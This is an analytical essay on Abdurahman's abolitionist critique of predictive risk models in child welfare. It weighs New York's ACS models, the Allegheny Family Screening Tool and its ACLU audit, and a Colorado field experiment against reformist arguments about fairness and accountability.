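In the Kroll report, Abdurahman finds a motive for joining prediction to services. Kroll praised the ACS models because they aimed to give high-need families more services rather than pick out children for removal. It added that agencies using models to screen cases inevitably faced "difficult questions about the 'false positive' rates". Abdurahman reads this as advice that agencies can avoid scrutiny by attaching the score to an offer of help, because fewer people will then ask how often it is wrong.

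The quoted passage also allows a more innocent reading. A sensible agency would accept more mistaken flags when they lead to a parenting class than when they lead to foster care, because the class does less damage. But this reading assumes that the services are harmless, and they are not if Kaye's and Harris's experiences are at all typical.

Most of the severe-harm model's flags were wrong, so the question Kroll thought ACS could avoid is worth asking even when nobody loses a child.

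ACS supervises far more children than it removes. Of the 84,000 children it investigated in 2019, it removed about 3,400. The 45,000 in preventive services were roughly thirteen times the number removed. Abdurahman compares this with misdemeanour policing, in which most cases end without jail or a conviction but the authorities still gain a hold over people.

How much of this the models caused is a separate question. The severe-harm model selects investigations that are already open, so it cannot have started any of the 84,000. Preventive services were also growing before the Act. In *ACS* (2017), a press release welcoming the Kroll report, the New York City Administration for Children's Services (ACS) announced that it had added 22 per cent more preventive places that year and cleared the waiting list. It had also increased its staff of retired police detectives, who help with investigations,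 by 26 per cent since March, to 173. Hiring former detectives extends policing fairly literally, and ACS did not need an algorithm to do it. The totals also don't separate the children among the 45,000 who would otherwise have gone into foster care from those ACS would have left alone, and only the latter count as net-widening.

Eiermann came closer to a test by comparing more than a million investigations in 121 counties, including several large ones in New York, from the year before and the year after each county began using risk scores during investigations. He matched children on county, race, sex, type of allegation and history of maltreatment. The share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, about 4 per cent of its earlier level, and fell clearly among Black and Hispanic children. Among the 10 per cent of children with the highest estimated risk,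 the share rose by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average child in the system to come from a family on public assistance. Confirmed maltreatment in the following year did not fall.

On this evidence, the net became slightly smaller overall but tighter around the poorest families. The overall shrinkage counts against a general claim of widening, while the tightening supports Abdurahman's claim that the models discipline poor people. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, also counts against general widening. It found that workers with a risk tool investigated low-score Black children about as often as other low-score children. But Eiermann counted confirmed findings, not enrolments in services. ACS did not substantiate Kassy's case but then made a referral to a parents' group, and Kassy would appear in his data as a family the system had let go.

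### Housing vouchers and the federal pilots

The model that helps ACS ration about 100 housing vouchers is a hard case for Abdurahman's argument, because a voucher is the kind of material help that abolitionists ask for. Several parents told Washington that being flagged by ACS had raised their priority for public housing.

Defector objects that the algorithm hides a political choice to leave everyone else without a home. ACS spends more than $300 million a year on preventive services but has only 100 vouchers to give. As long as there are only 100, somebody has to choose among the families, and a lottery or a caseworker's preference would leave just as many without a voucher. The model does not bring more families under ACS's scrutiny by itself, but handing out housing through ACS could, because a parent who needs a home then has a reason to stay in contact with an agency that can take her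 children. If the housing authority distributed the same vouchers with the same model, that reason would disappear.

The agency's Service Utilization Model is plainly meant to reduce supervision, and its predictions do so if staff use them to close the cases of low-risk families who have been in services for a long time.

In May 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million for pilots of predictive models. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), it promised that the models would identify low-risk families whom agencies could safely divert from the system and flag high-risk cases for immediate attention. Eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation each won roughly $600,000 for three-year projects planned to start on 30 September. Some projects will sort hotline calls, and others will work on foster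 placements or caseworkers' paperwork, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Adams told StateScoop that the projects were for "decision support, not decision making".

Diversion subjects fewer families to policing if an agency closes cases it would otherwise have investigated. But Roberts's argument applies in full if diversion means referring families to services they cannot comfortably refuse. Which families a model scores matters even more. Ranking families who have already been reported can at worst keep them under supervision for longer, while searching other records for unreported families can bring new ones under supervision.

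Nebraska's plan could keep more families together or extend policing to more of them. In *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026), the state's health department (DHHS) promises to prevent unnecessary foster care, and also to combine data from several sources to find families at higher risk "before a crisis occurs". Abdurahman warned in the 2022 essay that agencies would eventually score whole populations, whatever they promised. Abdurahman had no evidence that ACS intended to do this, and Nebraska's press release doesn't provide any, but it shows that officials find searching early attractive. The grant rules also forbid spending on "DEI-related research", which may discourage the ten jurisdictions from studying whether their models treat racial groups differently.

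### What the ledger leaves out

The 2021 comment adapts its title from W. E. B. Du Bois's *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903), and its central claim is that nobody can calculate those souls. Abdurahman gives two reasons. First, statistical models find traits that correlate with bad outcomes, and people then treat those traits as the cause, so being poor or Black starts to look like the danger. Second, official records contain only some of what agencies did to families and almost nothing of what families did to protect themselves.

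The MercyFirst accusation shows what they mean. The supervisor demanded that Abdurahman bring their nephew back to the building, but Abdurahman called their babysitters and took the children to a hospital instead. Abdurahman believes that if they had obeyed, the agency would have kept their nephew, investigators would probably have marked the case as indicated, and the other children would have been taken too. All of that would have gone into the files as evidence of a dangerous home, even though only Abdurahman's response to the supervisor would have been different.

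Abdurahman uses the term "Get Out mathematics" for counting that starts with what official records leave out, including the mother who refuses to open the door without a warrant, the relatives who take children in, and the part that institutions played in the harm. The idea combines Jordan Peele's film *Get Out* with a question from the scholar Katherine McKittrick, who asks what would happen if we trusted a woman who "says she was born free", although the record treats this as a lie, and counted differently from there. Abdurahman gives no equations and no method for collecting the missing information. They may have good reason not to, since a child-welfare agency could use a careful record of how families escape it.

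The developers of risk models could fairly answer that they never tried to calculate a soul. Weiner and Chor told their audience that prediction is not causality, is not a crystal ball and is not free of error. A model estimates how often an outcome occurs among people with similar records, and the estimate can be accurate without determining what any one of them will do. Without models, caseworkers would still be guessing about the future when they decide whether a child can stay at home that night. The ACS auditors found the severe-harm model more accurate than the agency's old rules of thumb.

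Abdurahman is right if they mean that we cannot know from a family's score what that family will do, as the developers agree, but wrong if they mean that the records contain no information about what will happen. The first claim is enough to object to any serious burden that falls on a family because of its score. It also applies to investigators' own suspicions, since ACS fails to substantiate almost four in five of its cases. The harm a wrong guess does to the family therefore matters more than whether a person or a program made it.

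## Can a fairer and more accountable algorithm fix the problem?

Child-welfare agencies could try to reduce the harm from wrong predictions by making them more accurate, checking that errors do not fall harder on Black families, and letting parents challenge a score. This is roughly the programme of the fairness, accountability and transparency framework, a research and policy approach that measures and corrects bias in algorithms, opens them to inspection and assigns responsibility for their effects. Abdurahman considers it helpful only as "a narrow set of methods for adjudicating downstream impact". Researchers can use it to establish whether a tool treats racial groups alike and who is responsible if it does not. But the framework rests on the assumption that the agency may sort families by risk, so in Abdurahman's view it limits redress to adjusting the tool's parts.

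In the 2021 comment, Abdurahman accepts that biased data produce biased predictions, as when police patrol some neighbourhoods heavily, record more crime there, and are sent back by a model trained on those records. But clean data would not settle whether the state should make such predictions at all. Publishing the model would not settle it either, because people can learn exactly how an agency judges families without gaining any say in whether it should judge them.

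### From prisons to AI ethics

Abdurahman had made a similar objection about prisons two years earlier, in their 2019 essay "FAT* Be Wilin'". (FAT* was then the abbreviation for the field's main academic conference.) Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) quote the essay in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, while discussing how researchers should classify people by race. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes had suggested letting a program infer "race-like" categories from patterns of segregation. In the quoted passage, Abdurahman says that people should not only contest how algorithms generate such categories but also "viscerally reject the notion human beings should be placed in cages".

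Someone who opposes imprisonment has no use for a fairer way of choosing whom to imprison. The same reasoning applies to child welfare only if investigating families is also wrong in itself or does more harm than good, and reformers and abolitionists disagree about that. Hanna and colleagues, who all worked at Google, take a middle position. They want researchers to ask who is classifying people and why, but they still think measuring race is important for detecting unequal effects. They presented their paper at the conference named in Abdurahman's title, so researchers in the field were at least willing to hear the objection.

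By the end of 2021, Abdurahman had extended the criticism to AI ethics generally. *A Body of Work That Cannot Be Ignored* (2021), their introduction to an issue of the magazine Logic, discusses Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google dismissed in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models. Thousands of Google workers and outside supporters supported an open letter demanding her reinstatement. Abdurahman compares the letter to the Franck Report, in which Manhattan Project physicists urged the US government in June 1945 not to use the atomic bomb on Japan. They argue that in both cases, people who understood a technology appealed to the conscience of an institution that would never listen, when they should have been building a mass movement.

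The comparison works less well for a city agency, which has to answer records requests, defend lawsuits and disclose its tools. But a related concern about funding does apply. In *Economies of Virtue*, a collection that includes an interview with Abdurahman, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) argue that people who study AI ethics often depend financially on the organisations they are meant to hold to account. In child welfare, Allegheny County commissioned the Stanford evaluation that a developer of its screening tool cites in the tool's favour. The evaluation may still be right, but an agency that pays for research can choose which questions to ask.

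### What Abdurahman keeps from the framework

In the 2021 comment, Abdurahman keeps part of the framework, singling out accountability as "the through-line" between present efforts to reduce harm and "an imagining of the world otherwise", as long as abolition is the goal.

Several of Abdurahman's complaints about ACS are ordinary demands for accountability. ACS has an external ethics advisory board, but it appears to have chosen the model, its inputs and its purpose without consulting the board, and nothing obliges it to follow or publish the board's advice. If ACS broke its promise and began scoring every child in the city, no law would require it to tell families or give them a remedy. Abdurahman even offers a qualified defence of official procedure, writing that public agencies are hard to hold to account but an outside software supplier is harder still.

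Abdurahman's research also depends on transparency. ACS took nine months to answer a records request and then released three heavily redacted documents, but Abdurahman traced the contracts and data systems through other public records. This undercuts their claim that demands for transparency have made new forms of surveillance harder for the public to see. The comment gives no clear example of that happening, and its own findings show disclosure making surveillance easier to see.

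Scrutiny has also helped to stop some tools rather than just adjust them. The Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that New Zealand scrapped a plan to score children after documents revealed that the responsible minister had objected: "These are children, not lab rats." California moved away from a statewide tool after a three-year pilot, and The Markup reports that a state review found it would not keep children safer and could increase racial bias. But an agency that drops a tool keeps all its other powers. An evaluation can also help keep a tool in use. Los Angeles County found no increase in racial bias during its own pilot and adopted the tool permanently.

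### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Much of the argument about reform concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County launched in 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool estimates each child's chance of entering foster care within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5 per cent of the children in the developers' test data, so a child who scores 20 has an estimated risk in roughly the top 5 per cent. But agencies remove fewer than half of the children who receive that score.

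The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) led an audit of the tool. Its paper *The Devil is in the Details* explains how the county uses the scores. If anyone in the household scores 18 or more and a child on the report is under 16, staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. If everyone scores 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, the tool recommends no investigation. Staff use their own judgement for the rest. Under state law, allegations of abuse or severe neglect go straight to investigation.

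Defenders of the AFST compare it with what staff would do without it. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that workers should not have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". She sees the score as a check on their personal biases. The county and the developers also say the tool can weed out baseless reports and so leave staff more time for children who need protection. This is a serious argument, because Baron and colleagues found unequal treatment in the decisions of human screeners and investigators.

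The results in Allegheny have been less impressive. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that, between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool's scores alone would have required investigations for 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children reported for neglect. Staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time, and their decisions narrowed the gap. The county called the research hypothetical because the tool never acts alone. But the developers' unpublished analysis found "no statistically significant effect" on the racial gap in investigations.

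Parents cannot see their scores. Dalton defends this because disclosure might discourage people from seeking help. Officials in Larimer County, Colorado, who were testing a similar tool, planned to share scores because they thought it unethical not to. According to The Markup, the US Justice Department was examining the AFST in 2023 for possible civil rights violations, and the tool was still in use in May 2025.

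### What the audits found

The ACLU researchers obtained records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables, and the weights of the model used in July 2021. They recalculated the scores under different rules for combining them and retrained the model without certain kinds of data.

The rule for combining children's scores made a large difference to the racial gap. When the researchers scored children individually, most scores were about equally common among Black and non-Black families. But the county judges each household by its highest score. Under its rules, 33 per cent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of non-Black households. Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the gap.

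Some of the data added almost nothing to the model's accuracy. Of the reports about Black households, 27 per cent involved someone who had at some time been in the juvenile probation system, compared with 9 per cent for other households. The researchers measured how often the model ranked a child who was later removed from home above one who was not. This measure, called the area under the curve, fell from 0.739 to 0.737 when they left out the probation data. It fell by the same amount when they left out every variable recording whether someone had *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits.

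This is a good argument for reform, because the county could stop marking families permanently for their past with almost no loss of accuracy. But the benefit would be small. Among reports involving five or more people, the county's rules recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others. Removing the "ever" variables reduced the gap only from 17.4 points to 15.6. Abdurahman wrote before the audit, but this result fits their complaint about adjusting parts of the system well.

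Higher scores for Black households do not alone prove that the model is wrong, since agencies may remove more of their children. But Baron and colleagues found that agencies place Black children in foster care more readily than white children at the same risk, so a model that predicted removals perfectly would reproduce that inequality. The ACLU researchers decline to call the AFST fair or unfair, partly because a high score can help cause the removal it predicts. They also warn that a model can pass fairness tests and still worsen the harms of an oppressive system, a position closer to Abdurahman's than to the county's.

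In its own audit, ACS acknowledged that the data used to train the severe-harm model probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", and that geography and similar variables may partly act as proxies for race. A spokesperson told The Markup that the agency's audits check whether the model performs similarly for all racial and ethnic groups and makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. The Markup's article gives no results by group, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model meets these standards.

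Passing the test would not show that a model gives the same score to children in equal danger. A child's history includes earlier reports and findings. If people report Black families more readily, two children in equal danger will have different histories, and the model can score them differently and still pass.

The New York Civil Liberties Union supports the Digital Fairness Act, a state bill that would require a civil rights audit before an agency deploys an automated tool. The bill would also entitle people to know when an agency had used such a tool on them and to contest the result. ACS does not tell New York parents when its model flags their case, so the bill would be a real gain for them, although it would leave the agency's power to investigate them intact.

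### A field experiment in Colorado

The best evidence that a risk score can reduce racial inequality comes from an experiment that the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in a large, mostly white county in Colorado. *Better Together?* describes the trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Staff discussed each report in teams of about six, and a computer randomly decided for each household whether they could see a risk score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and, like Allegheny's, predicted placement in foster care within two years. Teams were free to ignore it. The analysis covers 4,681 children and uses hospital records for the 3,431 whose first report came in the trial's first year.

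When staff could see the scores, children had 29 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index of five kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.06 standard deviations. The index had been higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, and these gaps shrank by 53 to 84 per cent. The four reductions are statistically significant only when tested together, so the data are good evidence that the gaps changed but can't establish that the gap for Black children in particular did.

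The scores also affected whom staff investigated. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were far more likely than others to face an investigation when staff could not see the score. The difference was 43 percentage points in the main regression, although the paper's text gives 60. The difference almost disappeared when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have given staff the confidence to leave a family alone.

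These figures are based on about 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The reduction is smaller and not statistically significant in the analysis that the researchers registered in advance. Two developers of the AFST led the research programme that included the trial, though Grimon and Mills conducted the evaluation with funding from Princeton. The result is promising, but other counties would need to replicate it.

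The Colorado experiment still contradicts some abolitionist claims. Abdurahman writes that automated decision systems accelerate and scale institutional racism. The Colorado evidence suggests the opposite, at least when people make the final decision. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm acting alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it. The experiment also challenges the idea that investigations do not protect children. Staff did not investigate more families, so injuries seem to have fallen because staff made better choices about which families to visit. Those choices could only have reduced injuries if some visits prevent them.

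The experiment has little bearing on the harm that investigations do. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that investigations can be "intrusive and traumatic", but they measure outcomes using hospital records, and their theoretical model assumes that overestimating a child's risk does not harm the child. A night-time visit like the one to Abdurahman's home would count as harmless unless a child later went to hospital. The score also did not reduce the number of investigations. The trial did not test whether money or housing would have prevented more injuries.

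These replies are inferences from Abdurahman's position, since the comment appeared more than three years before the paper. A reformer could answer that fewer injuries are a clear gain if the number of investigations stays the same. That is persuasive if the agency keeps investigating at that rate, but abolitionists want to change the rate.

### Equal treatment of unequal reports

A screening tool is used only after someone has made a report, so it cannot correct for who gets reported. In an invented example, teachers, doctors and neighbours report 500 of the 10,000 children in one group and 100 of the 10,000 in another. The agency treats every report alike and investigates 40 per cent from each group, or 200 children in the first and 40 in the second. An audit of its decisions would find no difference in treatment, yet a child in the first group is five times as likely to be investigated.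 The real reporting gap in New York City is wider. According to The Markup, people report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families.

The agency could equalise the totals by investigating only 8 per cent of the reports about the first group. But it would then be treating similar reports differently because of race, and might leave children in danger. The five-to-one gap in this example is not necessarily unjust, because the first group may face more danger, but a fair screening score cannot remove it. Removing it would require changing why people make reports, for example by ending mandated reporting, as Roberts proposes, or by reducing poverty.

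Fairness after a report still matters, because the unequal treatment that Baron and colleagues found arose entirely after the call.

### How far the two positions differ

| | Reform | Abolition |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Biased, inaccurate or secret scores | An agency with the power to investigate and separate families |
| The evidence that counts | Error rates, racial gaps and harm to children | What agencies do to families, including what their records omit |
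| The remedy | Audit, correct or withdraw the tool, and let families contest scores | Shrink the agency and support families without it |
| A perfectly accurate tool | A success, if it leads to help that works | Still a tool of policing |

The legal scholar Stephanie Glaberson has written two articles that fall between these positions. *Coding Over the Cracks* (2019) warns against adding predictive software to a child-protection system that is already broken. A reformer could accept this warning and repair the system first. Abdurahman cites the article but says prediction does more than hide the system's faults, because it fits into programmes that sort parents by risk and bring more of them under supervision.

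Glaberson's *The Epistemic Injustice of Algorithmic Family Policing* (2024) is closer to Abdurahman's position, as its use of "family policing" suggests. Epistemic injustice means wronging people by giving what they know less weight than it deserves. An agency does this to a parent when it uses a score built from caseworkers' records, if the score includes the agency's version of events and leaves out the parent's. Reformers could answer part of the objection by letting parents see and correct their files, but the agency would still decide whether to believe them.

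The table's last entry for abolition is an inference, since Abdurahman does not discuss a perfectly accurate tool but writes that people harmed by these systems are not asking for more accuracy. Perhaps they should ask for it, because when ACS's developers described the severe-harm model in 2019, only about one in five of its flags was right. If the recorded outcome were a true measure of harm, a perfect model would flag fewer than half as many children and leave the other families alone. Anyone who wants fewer families under supervision has a reason to want that accuracy, even if they would rather the agency responded to a flag with rent money than with another home visit.
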